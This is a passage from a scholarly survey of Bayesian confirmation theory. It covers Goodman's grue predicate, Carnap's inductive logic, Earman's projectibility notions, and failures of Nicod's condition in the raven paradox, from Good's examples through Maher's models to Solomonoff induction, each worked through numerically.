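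The argument still holds after earlier observations, because they change μ and the same calculation applies to the new μ. It also extends to several predicates. With "raven" and "black", four unknown proportions replace θ, one for each combination of the two, and they add to 1. The inequality then holds for any combination ψ, provided D describes a and b in the same way or does not describe them at all. It can fail if D includes the facts that a is a raven and b is not, because someone may believe that the larger the proportion of ravens that are black, the smaller the proportion of other things that are black.

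Under mild conditions on μ, a person who keeps observing cases will come to think that θ is close to the observed frequency. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* describes this as a solution to Hume's problem of why the future should resemble the past. The solution works only for people who already judge the cases exchangeable, and someone could judge emeralds exchangeable with respect to being grue instead of being green.

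### How much one case counts

Weak projectability puts no lower limit on the gain other than zero. Carnap's late system makes the choice explicit. After n observations, of which k were positive, the probability that the next case is positive is

(k + λγ)/(n + λ)

where γ is the probability before any observations and λ is a positive number that determines how slowly people learn. If γ is 1/2, the probabilities are as follows:

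| λ | Before any cases | After one positive case | After ten positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

(The 0.50 in the last row is more precisely 0.505, so even there one case has some effect.) Carnap tried many examples and concluded that λ should be 1 or 2. Maher argues for 2, the value at which the formula agrees with Laplace's rule when γ is 1/2. Strong projectability holds for every value of λ, so it gives no reason to prefer one value over another.

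As λ grows without limit, the gain shrinks to zero, and the resulting probability distribution satisfies only the weak form. One well-known example is the uniform distribution, which gives the same probability to every complete description of the objects. With "raven" and "black", each object has a 1/4 chance of being a black raven, independently of the rest. After a million black ravens and nothing else, the next object still has a 1/4 chance of being one. Afshar and Sunehag note that the uniform distribution is the most common choice for representing complete ignorance, and that nobody who uses it can learn by induction.

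Weak projectability therefore rules out people who treat each white swan as a reason to expect the next to be some other colour, but allows people who treat it as irrelevant to the next swan's colour. It also allows someone for whom the emeralds seen so far don't change the probability that the next is green or the probability that it is grue, since equality is enough for both.

### Earman's limit notions

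John Earman used the phrase "weakly projectible" in a different sense in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). He considered an endless series of objects in which every case observed so far is positive. A predicate is weakly projectible in Earman's sense if the probability that the next object has it tends to 1 as the number of observed cases grows. It is strongly projectible in his sense if the probability that the next m objects all have it tends to 1 as both m and the number of observed cases grow. Marc Lange explains that Earman wanted a sense of the word in which "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" could not both be projectible. Lange thinks Earman overlooked another sense, which connects projectability with lawlikeness as Goodman had intended.

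A predicate ψ is weakly projectible in Earman's sense whenever the generalisation that every object in the series is ψ has a prior probability above zero. Let α be that prior probability, and let P(n) be the probability that the first n objects are all ψ.

1. P(n) never increases as n grows, because each further object is another chance for the run to end.
2. P(n) never falls below α, because the first n objects are all ψ whenever every object is.
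3. A sequence of numbers that never increases and never falls below α must approach some limit L, and L is at least α, so it is above zero.
4. After n positive cases, the probability that the next is positive is P(n + 1)/P(n). Both numbers approach L, so their ratio approaches L/L, which is 1.

The proof does not assume exchangeability. It also establishes Earman's strong form, since P(n + m)/P(n) is at least L/P(n) for every m, and L/P(n) approaches 1 as n grows. The proof also limits how often someone can doubt that the next case will be positive. Suppose a person gives the generalisation a probability of 1 in 1,000 and then sees only positive cases. That person can give the next case a probability below 0.9 at most 65 times, because 0.9^66 is less than 1/1,000.

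A positive starting probability for the generalisation is sufficient for Earman's weak form but not necessary. If μ is uniform, P(n) is 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0, so the generalisation has probability zero. But after n positive cases, the next is positive with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which tends to 1. Earman's strong form fails here. After 99 positive cases, the next is positive with probability 100/101, but the next hundred are all positive with probability only P(199)/P(99) = 1/2.

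Carnap's own systems give every such generalisation about an endless series a probability of zero, and Karl Popper criticised them for this. Groves reports that Carnap was interested in systems without this feature, such as those Jaakko Hintikka later developed. But Carnap also thought that people can often reason about the instances of a general law without using the law itself.

Earman's weak form and the weak projectability inequality are logically independent. Someone who treats each object as a fair coin toss satisfies the inequality, but their probability for the next case stays at 1/2, so Earman's weak form fails. Even strong projectability does not imply Earman's weak form. If someone is certain that θ is at most 0.9 and thinks all values up to 0.9 are equally likely, every positive case raises their probability for the next one, but that probability never exceeds 0.9.

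Conversely, weak projectability can fail while Earman's condition holds. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the council has switched on every lamp in an endless row of street lamps. Otherwise it has switched on every other lamp, and it is equally likely to have started with the first or the second. Each lamp is on with probability 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. Seeing that the first lamp is on lowers the probability that the second is on to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, which violates weak projectability. But if the second lamp is also on, all the others must be, so each later lamp has probability 1 of being on, and Earman's condition holds.

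## What happens when weak projectability is applied to every predicate

Afshar and Sunehag state weak projectability for any predicate built from basic ones with "and", "or" and "not". If "green" and "examined before t" are both basic, the rule therefore covers "grue" as well as "green". A person's probabilities can satisfy the rule for either predicate alone, but they can satisfy it for both only if emeralds examined before t give no information about the colour of later ones.

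### One emerald on each side of t

Let a be an emerald examined before t, and b an emerald not examined before t. Let D contain these facts, and suppose that every emerald is either green or blue. Then "a is grue" is equivalent to "a is green", and "b is grue" is equivalent to "b is blue". The proof has four steps.

1. Weak projectability for "green" requires that pr(b is green, given a is green and D) ≥ pr(b is green, given D).
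2. Weak projectability for "grue" requires that pr(b is blue, given a is green and D) ≥ pr(b is blue, given D).
3. Since b is either green or blue, the two left-hand sides add up to 1, and so do the two right-hand sides.
4. If either left-hand side were greater than its right-hand side, the left-hand total would be greater than the right-hand total. Both inequalities must therefore be equalities.

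So finding that a is green must leave the probability that b is green unchanged. Strong projectability cannot hold for both predicates, because adding the two strict inequalities gives 1 > 1.

Suppose a person gives each of two emeralds, a and b, a 1/2 chance of being green, and gives "both are green" a probability of 1/3. That is 1/12 more than the 1/4 it would have if the two colours were independent. Both are grue if a is green and b is blue, which has probability 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or 1/12 less than 1/4. The two differences from independence are always equal in size and opposite in sign.

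*Gruesome Predictions* has a similar model with two emeralds and points out that the prior already determines the probability that the second is green given that the first is. That probability equals pr(both green) divided by pr(first green). When people who reason this way choose their prior, before seeing any emeralds, they decide how a green emerald will affect the probability that the next one is green.

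The proof needs the assumption that there are only two colours. Sober notes in *No Model, No Inference* that the same evidence can otherwise confirm both incompatible predictions. Suppose a person gives probability 1/2 to stones a and b both being red, 1/4 to both being green, and 1/4 to a being green and b blue. Finding that a is green then raises the probability that b is green from 1/4 to 1/2, and the probability that b is blue by the same amount. But if "grue" means "examined before t and green, or not examined before t and not green", the proof works with any number of colours.

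### Predicates that single out objects

The date t matters only because it separates a from b, and a predicate can separate any two objects. Consider the predicate "is a and is heavy, or is not a and is red". Weak projectability for this predicate requires that a's being heavy not make it less probable that b is red. If we replace "red" with "not red", the rule requires that a's being heavy not make it more probable that b is red. Together, the two requirements imply that whether a is heavy is irrelevant to whether b is red, and the same argument works for any pair of properties.

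The rule also has to hold when D describes other objects in full. So if it covers every predicate of this kind, no number of observed objects can change the probability of anything about the next one. Wesley Salmon thought a purely logical theory of probability would have this result. According to Groves, Salmon argued in 1967 that the unobserved is logically independent of the observed, so no logical relation could make one evidence for the other.

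Afshar and Sunehag's rule does not go that far, because their predicates cannot mention particular objects. Even so, it can prevent us from applying what we learn about one class of things to another. Suppose "green" and "examined before t" are the only basic predicates, so there are four kinds of emerald, and someone uses Carnap's formula with λ = 4 and a starting probability of 1/4 for each kind. If k of the first n emeralds observed are of a given kind, the probability that the next is of that kind is (k + 1)/(n + 4).

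If this person learns that one emerald is green, but not when it was examined, the probability that another is green rises from 1/2 to 3/5. Learning only that an emerald is grue raises the probability that another is grue by the same amount. Strong projectability therefore holds for both predicates as long as the examination dates are unknown.

Now suppose the person learns that an emerald is green and was examined before t. The probability that another emerald is green rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if it was examined before t, but stays at 1/2 otherwise. With this prior, people can learn from emeralds examined before t about others examined before t, but not about the rest. The same thing can happen with "raven" in place of "examined before t", so the difficulty can also arise with ordinary predicates.

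### Ten green emeralds

As with Goodman's marbles, applying Laplace's rule of succession to both "green" and "grue" leads to a contradiction. After ten green emeralds have been examined before t, the rule gives an emerald first examined after t an 11/12 chance of being green and an 11/12 chance of being blue.

Maher derives the rule from the assumption that every value of an unknown chance is equally likely. A person can make this assumption about the chance that an emerald is green or about the chance that it is grue, but not about both. The first choice leads to the prediction that the eleventh emerald will be green, and the second to the prediction that it will be blue.

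Exchangeability does not help to choose between them. Schwarz notes that people who confidently expect to see 100 black ravens and then a white one do not have exchangeable probabilities. That is true if they record each raven as black or white. But if they record each raven as "as expected" or "not as expected", they expect an unbroken series of "as expected", and their probabilities may be exchangeable.

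In an endless series with emeralds on both sides of t, only one prior is exchangeable both for green and for grue.

1. By de Finetti's theorem, exchangeability for green ensures that one green emerald never makes another less likely to be green. Exchangeability for grue ensures the same for grue.
2. By the proof about two emeralds, the colours of an early and a late emerald must then be independent. De Finetti's theorem allows this only if the chance of green has a single known value.
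3. An early emerald and a late one must be equally likely to be grue. So the chance of green must equal the chance of blue, and both are 1/2.

The only such prior therefore treats each emerald as an independent toss of a fair coin, so someone who uses it can't learn anything about unobserved emeralds from observed ones, no matter how many they observe.

### Why "all green" and "all grue" rise together

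The two predictions about the next emerald compete, but the two generalisations do not compete in the same way. Let E be the evidence that ten emeralds examined before t were all green. Each generalisation implies E, provided that people set out to examine emeralds rather than objects in general. So pr(E given the generalisation) is 1 in both cases, and Bayes' theorem gives

pr(all green, given E) = pr(all green) / pr(E)

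pr(all grue, given E) = pr(all grue) / pr(E)

If E was not certain beforehand, dividing by pr(E) raises both probabilities by the same factor. So green emeralds confirm "all emeralds are grue" in the sense of raising its probability.

Suppose someone considers three possibilities. All emeralds are green, all are grue, or each one's colour depends on a separate toss of a fair coin. The prior probabilities are 9, 1 and 90 per cent. (The table ignores the tiny chance that the tosses make every emerald green or every emerald grue.)

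| Claim | Before any emeralds | After ten green ones |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 9% | 89.2% |
| All emeralds are grue | 1% | 9.9% |
| Colours depend on coin tosses | 90% | 0.9% |
| A later emerald is green | 54% | 89.7% |
| A later emerald is blue, and so grue | 46% | 10.3% |

Both generalisations become about 9.9 times as probable, because the evidence nearly rules out the coin-toss hypothesis. "All green" is still nine times as probable as "all grue", and examining more green emeralds before t cannot change this ratio. But the probability that a later emerald is grue falls from 46 to 10 per cent, so the evidence confirms "all emeralds are grue" while disconfirming its prediction about unexamined emeralds.

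Swapping the priors of the two generalisations would make this person expect later emeralds to be blue. If each started at 5 per cent, both would rise to just under 50 per cent, and a later emerald would still have a 1/2 chance of being green.

Sober measures confirmation by the difference between a hypothesis's new and old probabilities instead of their ratio. On that measure, "all green" gains about 80 percentage points and "all grue" about 9. He proves that whichever of the two has the higher prior gains more. The measure therefore matches common sense about emeralds only for people who already gave "all green" the higher prior.

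He also distinguishes how much evidence raises a prediction's probability from how probable the prediction becomes. If someone initially gives the next emerald a 20 per cent chance of being green, and seeing ten green emeralds raises this to 30 per cent, "green" has passed the test of strong projectability, but that person should still bet on blue.

Sober suggests that a higher prior for "all green" could come from people's expectations that emeralds have the same internal structure and that structure determines colour. He does not think that merely reporting one's own degrees of belief can support a hypothesis. He also rejects entrenchment as support, because a predicate's record describes only past events and the two hypotheses differ about later ones. Sober accepts that an assumption about structure is partly about the future. In his view, past experience and pure reasoning alone cannot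 provide a reason to prefer green. This is a reasonable account of how scientists proceed, but a person who expected the structure of emeralds to change at t would be making the same sort of assumption.

### Sober's urn

Goodman held that instances confirm only lawlike generalisations. Sober argues that this is false if confirming a generalisation means raising its probability. Suppose someone fills an urn with 1,000 balls drawn at random from a source that is half red and half green. Another person then draws 250 balls without replacement, and all are green. The probability that all 1,000 are green rises from 1 in 2^1000 to 1 in 2^750. But if they were all green it would be a fluke, and a tennis ball put into the urn would not turn green. The instances have therefore confirmed a generalisation known to be accidental.

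(In Sober's version, the person puts each ball back before drawing again, and he says that the next draw still has a 1/2 chance of being green. That is not quite right, because the same ball can come out twice. After 250 green draws with replacement, the chance would be about 60 per cent. The argument works exactly if the balls stay out.)

Goodman's own test, that an instance must lend credibility to other instances, gives a different result. Each ball still in the urn has a 1/2 chance of being green, as it had before anyone looked. The generalisation has become more probable only because 250 possible exceptions have been ruled out, as with the men in a room who might be third sons. Goodman would say that the green balls have not confirmed it, and Sober's example does not refute him in that sense of "confirm".

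A different urn poses a bigger problem for Goodman. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the balls came from an all-green source or from one that was half red. The first green ball raises the probability that the next is green from 3/4 to 5/6, so support passes to other instances, as in the copper example. Yet a tennis ball put into this urn would not turn green either, so a generalisation can pass Goodman's test without supporting claims about what would have happened otherwise. Sober points out that scientists often study populations that came together by chance. Population biologists, for example, could not test their generalisations by sampling if only laws could gain support from instances.

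Lange had hoped to exclude grue by connecting projectability with lawlikeness. In *Earman on the Projectibility of Grue* (1994), he concedes that we cannot tell whether this solves the riddle until someone gives an account of lawlikeness.

### Carnap's restricted axiom

If a person's probabilities cannot make both "green" and "grue" projectable across t, the rule must not cover both. Carnap's last proposal was to restrict the axiom of instantial relevance, which says that one case of a property makes another more probable, to what he called descriptional attributes. These are roughly the properties he had earlier called purely qualitative.

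Groves sets out a simple version in which the language has two predicates, "green" and "grue", and a further assumption states how they are related. The axiom applies only to "green", and the behaviour of "grue" follows. One grue emerald makes another more likely if both are on the same side of t, but less likely if one is early and the other late.

Carnap distinguished pure inductive logic, in which people state axioms and derive their consequences, from applied inductive logic, in which they decide what the predicates mean. The restricted axiom belongs to the pure part, but any argument that the axiom excludes the right attributes belongs to the applied part. Groves thinks critics have overlooked this distinction and wrongly assumed that Carnap wanted axioms to suit every interpretation of the predicates.

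Maher defends Carnap's requirement that each basic property concern a single respect, which rules out grue because it combines colour and time. Philosophers object that somebody could treat colour-and-time as one respect. Maher replies that Carnap's examples are clear enough for "readers of good will", and that the basic properties of any particular system are listed explicitly. This reply is enough for building a system, but it would not persuade someone who had always projected "grue", even if they read Carnap's examples with good will.

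Groves's defence is that the system was never meant to persuade such a person. It encodes people's inductive assumptions without justifying them, and Carnap treated the choice of a system as a practical matter. Groves cites John Kemeny, who worked with Carnap and thought that Hume had already settled the question of justification. Kemeny thought the philosopher's task was to describe how scientists predict and to replace vague intuition with precise tools. On this view, the proof about two emeralds shows only that anyone who uses an inductive logic has to choose a system, which is no objection to inductive logic.

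### Restrictions that vary with the case

No fixed list of favoured predicates would be enough, because even ordinary ones can violate the inequality. In Groves's example, a tube of 14 sweets contains exactly three blackcurrant ones in random order, so each sweet has a 3/14 chance of being blackcurrant, or about 21 per cent. If the first is blackcurrant, the chance for each of the others falls to 2/13, or about 15 per cent.

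In another of his examples, an ecologist sees a lone tiger. The sighting suggests that the spot lies in the territory of a tiger without cubs, so the ecologist expects fewer tigers there than if a mother and her cubs used it. Suppose the two kinds of territory are equally likely, and that a solitary tiger appears in its territory on 10 per cent of days. In a family's territory, suppose tigers appear on 30 per cent of days, but a lone tiger on only 2 per cent. Before the sighting, the chance of seeing any tiger tomorrow is 20 per cent. After a lone tiger appears today, it falls to about 13 per cent.

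If the ecologist had learned only that some tiger appeared today, the chance would have risen to 25 per cent, since a family is seen more often. So the example is not quite the counterexample Groves wants. "A tiger appears" satisfies the inequality, and the chance of another sighting falls because the ecologist also learns that the tiger was alone. The sweets are a cleaner counterexample, because there one instance of a property makes another instance of the same property less probable.

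Sometimes "grue" is the right predicate to project. Moreland (1976), in *On Projecting Grue*, argued that nobody can rule this out in advance, because whether a predicate is projectable depends on the ways the sample is random. Suppose a factory makes glass beads in one colour until midnight and another afterwards. A visitor knows the colours are green and blue but not which came first. If a bead made before midnight is green, every bead made after midnight is blue. The visitor should therefore apply the axiom to "made before midnight and green, or made later and blue", not to "green".

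## When Nicod's condition holds and fails in probability models

Goodman and Quine both tried to repair instance confirmation by limiting the predicates it covers, but Nicod's condition can fail even for "raven" and "black", which people routinely project. The statistician I. J. Good showed this in 1967 with an example about drawing a bird at random.

### Good's two worlds

Suppose someone knows that the birds of the world fit one of two descriptions:

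| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Black ravens | 100 | 1,000 |
| White ravens | 0 | 1 |
| Other birds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

H, "all ravens are black", is true only in the first world. A bird picked at random is a black raven with probability 100/1,000,100 in the first world and 1,000/1,001,001 in the second. The second probability is about 9.99 times the first, so drawing a black raven is strong evidence that a white raven exists. If the two worlds were equally probable before the draw, the black raven lowers the probability of H from 50 per cent to about 9.1 per cent.

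Suppose the observer learns the two facts one at a time. Learning that the bird is a raven lowers the probability of H to 9.090 per cent, because ravens are about ten times as common in the second world. Learning that this raven is black then raises it to 9.098 per cent. The colour has to favour H, since H implies that any raven is black, but this increase is tiny compared with the earlier drop. Learning instead that the bird is not a raven raises the probability of H slightly, to 50.02 per cent.

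Quine's restriction of Nicod's condition to natural kinds does not help here, since ravens are a clear example of a natural kind. Fitelson and Hawthorne think the restricted condition has the same faults as the original (*How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*).

### Hempel's reply and Good's baby

Hempel replied in the same year that Good had put too much factual knowledge into the example. Hempel had meant the condition to apply when the observer has no background knowledge. Fitelson and Hawthorne distinguish this claim from the claims that the condition holds given some background knowledge, given what people actually know, or given every possible body of background knowledge. Good's example refutes only the last.

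Hempel's own theory makes it hard for him to limit the condition in this way. As Fitelson and Hawthorne point out, his 1945 definition implies that evidence which confirms a hypothesis given no background knowledge also confirms it given any background knowledge. They use this against his explanation of the raven paradox, which relied on background knowledge making a difference, but it also applies to his reply to Good. If a black raven confirms H when the observer knows nothing else, then by Hempel's definition it confirms H in Good's example too.

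In 1968 Good answered by imagining an infinitely intelligent newborn baby who knows logic and English and can reason with probabilities, but has seen nothing of the world. The baby thinks ravens are very unlikely to exist, and H is true if there are none, so it is almost sure of H. But it also thinks that ravens, if they exist, may well come in several colours, so seeing a black raven would make it less confident of H.

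For example, suppose the baby is 99 per cent sure there are no ravens. If there are some, the baby thinks it equally likely that all of them are black and that only half are, and expects the same number of ravens in either case. The probability of H is then 99.5 per cent. Observing a black raven rules out there being no ravens, and is twice as probable if all ravens are black as if half are. The probability of H therefore falls to 2/3.

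Fitelson and Hawthorne call this answer "rather lame". In their view, a proper counterexample needs a theory of what probabilities a person with no background knowledge should have, and Good only described probabilities that seemed reasonable to him. The complaint is fair, but Hempel had no such theory either. Emptying D would not have been enough, since, as Afshar and Sunehag note, a prior can have the same effect as background knowledge. Hempel would also have had to say which prior represents ignorance, and the usual choice, the uniform distribution, makes learning impossible.

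### Two effects of one observation

Afshar and Sunehag ask which priors make Nicod's condition true when D is only a record of past observations. In their first setting, D describes some objects completely, stating whether each is a raven and whether it is black, and none of these objects refutes H. This excludes an extreme case that Maher mentions, in which the observer knows that if there are any ravens, at least one is not black, so a black raven would refute H.

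Call an object an exception if it is F but not G. H is true if neither a nor any of the other unobserved objects is an exception. So pr(H given D) equals the probability that the others include no exception, multiplied by the probability that a is not one given that the others are not. After the observer finds that a is F and G, only the others are in doubt. Dividing the new probability of H by the old one gives

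pr(H given Fa, Ga, D) / pr(H given D) = X × Y

X = pr(no exception among the others, given Fa, Ga, D) / pr(no exception among the others, given D)

Y = 1 / pr(a is not an exception, given no exception among the others and D)

Y measures the effect of removing one possible exception, and it is always above 1 if a could have been an exception. X measures how observing a changes the probabilities for unobserved objects, and it can be above or below 1. Nicod's condition holds when the product XY is above 1.

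Three earlier examples show how the factors combine. In each, the observer already knows that both objects are F and learns that a is G.

| Example | X | Y | Change in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces of copper conduct | 1.11 | 1.2 | 5/8 to 5/6 |
| Two men in a room are third sons | 1 | 10 | 1/100 to 1/10 |
| Two rival companies grow | 0.4 | 5 | 1/10 to 2/10 |

Goodman cared only about X, the support that passes to other cases. H can gain probability through Y alone, as with the third sons, or through Y despite X, as with the companies.

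Afshar and Sunehag's Theorem 3.1 shows that Nicod's condition holds for every D in this setting if finding an object to be F and G never makes another unobserved object more likely to be an exception, whatever permitted background knowledge the observer has. In the proof, they take the other unobserved objects one at a time and treat those already considered as background knowledge. At each stage, observing a leaves the next object at least as likely as before not to be an exception. Multiplying these probabilities together shows that X is at least 1, and Y is above 1.

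Theorem 3.2 shows that Nicod's condition fails if two things are true. First, finding an F that is G always makes it more probable that any other unobserved object is an exception. Second, this increase is greater than the probability that *a* would be an exception if none of the others were.

1. Let b be one of the other unobserved objects. Let q be the probability, given D, that b is not an exception, and let p be the same probability after a turns out to be F and G. By the first condition, p is below q.
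2. Each of the remaining objects also becomes more likely to be an exception, so X is at most p/q.
3. By the second condition, the probability that a is not an exception, given that the others are not, is above 1 − (q − p). So Y is below 1/(1 − q + p).
4. The difference between q(1 − q + p) and p is (q − p)(1 − q), which is positive. So p/q is below 1 − q + p, and X × Y is below 1.

The second condition is easy to meet in a large population. Someone who has checked every object but one without finding an exception will usually think it very unlikely that the last object is an exception. Ruling out a single possible exception then raises the probability of H only slightly, and even a slight increase in the probability of exceptions elsewhere can outweigh it.

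These theorems turn a question about a generalisation into one about a single unobserved object. Afshar and Sunehag think that finding a round walnut makes it less probable that the next object is a walnut that is not round, in which case Nicod's condition holds. But they think that finding an old ogre would hardly make a young ogre less probable. Most people give ogres almost no chance of existing, and finding an old one would make them think young ones might exist too. If they had also checked every object but one and found no young ogre, they would think the last was unlikely to be one. Both conditions of Theorem 3.2 are then met, and an old ogre counts against "all ogres are old".

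The uniform distribution satisfies Theorem 3.1, since observing one object doesn't change the probabilities for any other. If H is "all ravens are black", each object has a 1/4 chance of being an exception, so H has probability (3/4)^N in a world of N objects. Observing a black raven removes one factor of 3/4 and makes H 4/3 times as probable. Observing any other object that is not an exception, such as a white shoe, has the same effect. A person can therefore satisfy Nicod's condition for every pair of predicates without learning anything about unobserved objects.

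### Maher's two models

Maher reached opposite results about Nicod's condition in 1999 and 2004, using different ways of assigning probabilities. The 1999 result used Carnap's formula, (k + λγ)/(n + λ), for the probability that the next object is of a kind seen k times in n observations. Here γ is the kind's initial probability, and a larger λ means slower learning. If "is an exception" is one of the basic kinds to which the formula applies, then after one black raven k = 0 and n = 1, so the probability that the next object is an exception falls from γ to λγ/(1 + λ). By Theorem 3.1, Nicod's condition holds.

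But this model does not distinguish a black raven from a white shoe. Neither is an exception, so observing either one lowers the probability of an exception by the same amount. Maher therefore concluded in 1999 that something that is neither black nor a raven also confirms H.

The 2004 model allows either that F and G are independent of each other in the population, a possibility written I, or that they may be connected. If I holds, people learn about F and G separately, applying Carnap's formula once to each. Otherwise the formula applies to the four combinations of F and G, as before. The probability of an exception is the average of the two results, weighted by pr(I) and 1 − pr(I).

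Maher's counterexample to Nicod's condition has only two objects, a and b, with λ = 2, pr(I) = 0.5, pr(F) = 0.001 and pr(G) = 0.1.

1. Before any observation, each object is an exception with probability 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009.
2. Suppose that a is an exception. If F and G are independent, b is F with probability (1 + 0.002)/3 = 0.334 and not G with probability (1 + 1.8)/3 = 0.933, so b is an exception with probability 0.312. Otherwise b is one with probability (1 + 0.0018)/3 = 0.334. The average is 0.323.
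3. Both objects are therefore exceptions with probability 0.0009 × 0.323 = 0.0003, and at least one of them is with probability 0.0009 + 0.0009 − 0.0003 = 0.0015. So pr(H) is 0.9985.
4. Now suppose instead that a is F and G. If F and G are independent, b is F with probability 0.334 and not G with probability (0 + 1.8)/3 = 0.6, so b is an exception with probability 0.2004. Otherwise b is one with probability (0 + 0.0018)/3 = 0.0006.
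5. The weights stay at one half each, because a was equally likely to be F and G on both possibilities. The average is 0.1005, so pr(H) is now 0.8995.

Observing one F that is G has lowered the probability of H by almost ten percentage points, for the reason Good gave in the case of the baby. H was probable at first mainly because F things were so unlikely to exist. Finding one makes another much more likely, and most things are not G. Ruling out a as an exception multiplies the probability of H by only 1.0006, while the greater chance that b is an F that is not G multiplies it by 0.900.

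The same settings give very different results in the two models, if F is "raven" and G is "black":

| Model | H before | After a black raven | After a black non-raven | After a thing that is neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnap's formula | 0.9985 | 0.9994 | 0.9994 | 0.9994 |
| Maher's 2004 model | 0.9985 | 0.8995 | 0.9995 | 0.9994 |

In the 2004 model, a white shoe confirms H, the hypothesis that all ravens are black, and a black raven disconfirms it. These results depend on the model's settings. If 20 per cent of things were expected to be ravens instead of 0.1 per cent, a black raven would raise the probability of H from 0.72 to 0.80. With the other settings unchanged, Nicod's condition fails only when pr(F), the probability that a thing is a raven, is below about 10.5 per cent. If pr(F) were 0.9 and pr(G), the probability that a thing is black, were 0.999, a non-black non-raven would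 lower the probability of H from 0.9985 to 0.8995.

Weak projectability does not ensure Nicod's condition. When D is empty, the 2004 model satisfies even the strong inequality for every predicate built from "raven" and "black", yet Nicod's condition fails. Observing one black raven raises the probability that b is a raven from 0.001 to 0.334, and the probability that b is black from 0.1 to 0.4. Observing one non-black raven makes another more probable. Projectability for "is an exception" implies only that learning that a is not an exception makes b less likely to be one. There are three ways of not being an exception, and only being a black raven makes other ravens more likely. Exchangeability does not ensure Nicod's condition either, since both of Maher's models are exchangeable.

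Maher concludes that Nicod's condition is false even when there is no background evidence. The model makes Good's argument precise, which is part of what Fitelson and Hawthorne wanted, but it does not show that a person who knows nothing should use this model with a low value of pr(F). Someone who finds Nicod's condition obvious could treat the result as a reason to reject the model. Afshar and Sunehag accept that one odd probability distribution cannot discredit a rule of induction, since every such rule fails for some distribution, so they prefer theorems that cover a whole class of distributions. They conclude that, in this setting, Nicod's condition is not significantly more reasonable than its denial.

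### The standard Bayesian answer and its hidden assumption

The usual argument that a white shoe confirms H, but too little to notice, makes three assumptions about an object picked at random.

- It is far more likely to be non-black than to be a raven.
- Whether H is true makes no difference to the probability that it is a raven.
- Whether H is true makes no difference to the probability that it is non-black.

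Suppose that, whether or not H is true, an object is a raven with probability 0.001 and non-black with probability 0.9, and that half of all ravens are black if H is false. The object is a black raven with probability 0.001 if H is true and 0.0005 if H is false, so finding one raises the probability of H from 50 to 66.7 per cent. It is a non-black non-raven with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.8995 if H is false, so finding one raises the probability of H from 50 to 50.014 per cent.

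The second assumption makes Nicod's condition hold for ravens, because it keeps the probability of H from falling when the object turns out to be a raven. Good's example violates this assumption, since ravens are ten times as common in the world where H is false. The third assumption makes the condition hold for non-black things. So the standard answer defends Nicod's condition for both wordings of H, but only under certain background beliefs.

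Peter Vranas objected in 2004 that the third assumption is essential to the standard argument and that hardly anyone had defended it. Afshar and Sunehag report that he saw no general reason why learning that an object is not black should leave the probability of H unchanged.

If half of all ravens are white and the proportion of non-black things is still 0.9, there must be fewer white shoes and other non-black non-ravens to compensate. Nothing we know about ravens and shoes suggests such a trade-off. It seems more natural to suppose that the colours of other things do not depend on the colours of ravens. An object then has probability 0.8995 of being a non-black non-raven whether or not H is true, so observing a white shoe does not change the probability of H. The probability that an object is non-black is 0.8995 if H is true and 0.9 if it is false.

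It is therefore not enough for the third assumption to be approximately true, as writers sometimes state it. The shoe's support for H is so small that an equally small error in the assumption can cancel or reverse it. The black raven supports H in both versions, since in each it is twice as probable if H is true. Fitelson and Hawthorne derive a Bayesian resolution from weaker assumptions, in response to worries that the usual ones are too strong.

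Karmon (2026) raises an objection to the standard answer that applies even if all three assumptions hold. People see far more non-black non-ravens than black ravens. In the illustration, they see about 900 for each black raven if H is true. Seeing one barely raises the probability of H, but 900 independent observations raise it from 50 to 62 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for one black raven. Someone could therefore learn a good deal about ravens without ever seeing one, which is the conclusion that seemed absurd to begin with. The calculation assumes random, independent draws, and people do not come across shoes that way. But the standard answer also assumes random draws, so its defenders cannot easily object. Karmon's argument and Vranas's both suggest that a white shoe should give H no support.

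### Solomonoff induction

The failures of Nicod's condition so far come from priors chosen to produce them. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) tests the condition on a general method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method represents observations as a string of symbols. The prior probability of a string is the probability that a universal computer prints something beginning with it when coin tosses supply the program. Each program of n bits has weight 1/2^n, so strings that a short program can produce are more probable.

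Leike and Hutter use four symbols, one for each combination of raven or not and black or not. H gets the total weight of all programs that never print the symbol for a non-black raven. They first construct a universal computer for which the prior is approximately as follows:

| What the programs print | Weight |
|---|---|
| Non-black non-ravens for ever | 1/2 |
| Black ravens for ever | 1/4 |
| One black raven, then non-black ravens for ever | almost 1/4 |
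| Everything else | a tiny remainder |

H begins with a probability of at least 75 per cent. As with Good's baby, most of this comes from the possibility that no ravens will appear, which here is the first row of programs. If the first object is a black raven, it refutes those programs and leaves the second and third rows with nearly equal weight, so H's probability falls to about 50 per cent.

Leike and Hutter then prove results that hold for any universal computer. They sort the programs still in play by whether they ever print a non-black raven and whether they predict the next symbol correctly:

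| | Predict the next symbol wrongly | Predict it correctly | Print nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never print a non-black raven | A | C | E |
| Eventually print one | B | D | |

The letters stand for total weights. After the observation, only C and D remain, so the probability of H changes from (A + C + E)/(A + B + C + D + E) to C/(C + D). It rises exactly when B × C exceeds D × (A + E). In the example, B is nearly zero and D × A is about 1/8, so the probability of H falls.

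Suppose that the objects a person sees follow some computable pattern, that none of them is a non-black raven, and that things other than black ravens keep appearing. The probability of H then tends to 1. But at some point in the sequence, seeing a black raven instead of the object that appeared would have lowered the probability of H. By then the person is almost certain of the pattern, and so of H. A black raven that broke the pattern would rule out every program except those that deviate from it at that step, and a certain minimum share of these go on to print a non-black raven, so H would become less probable.

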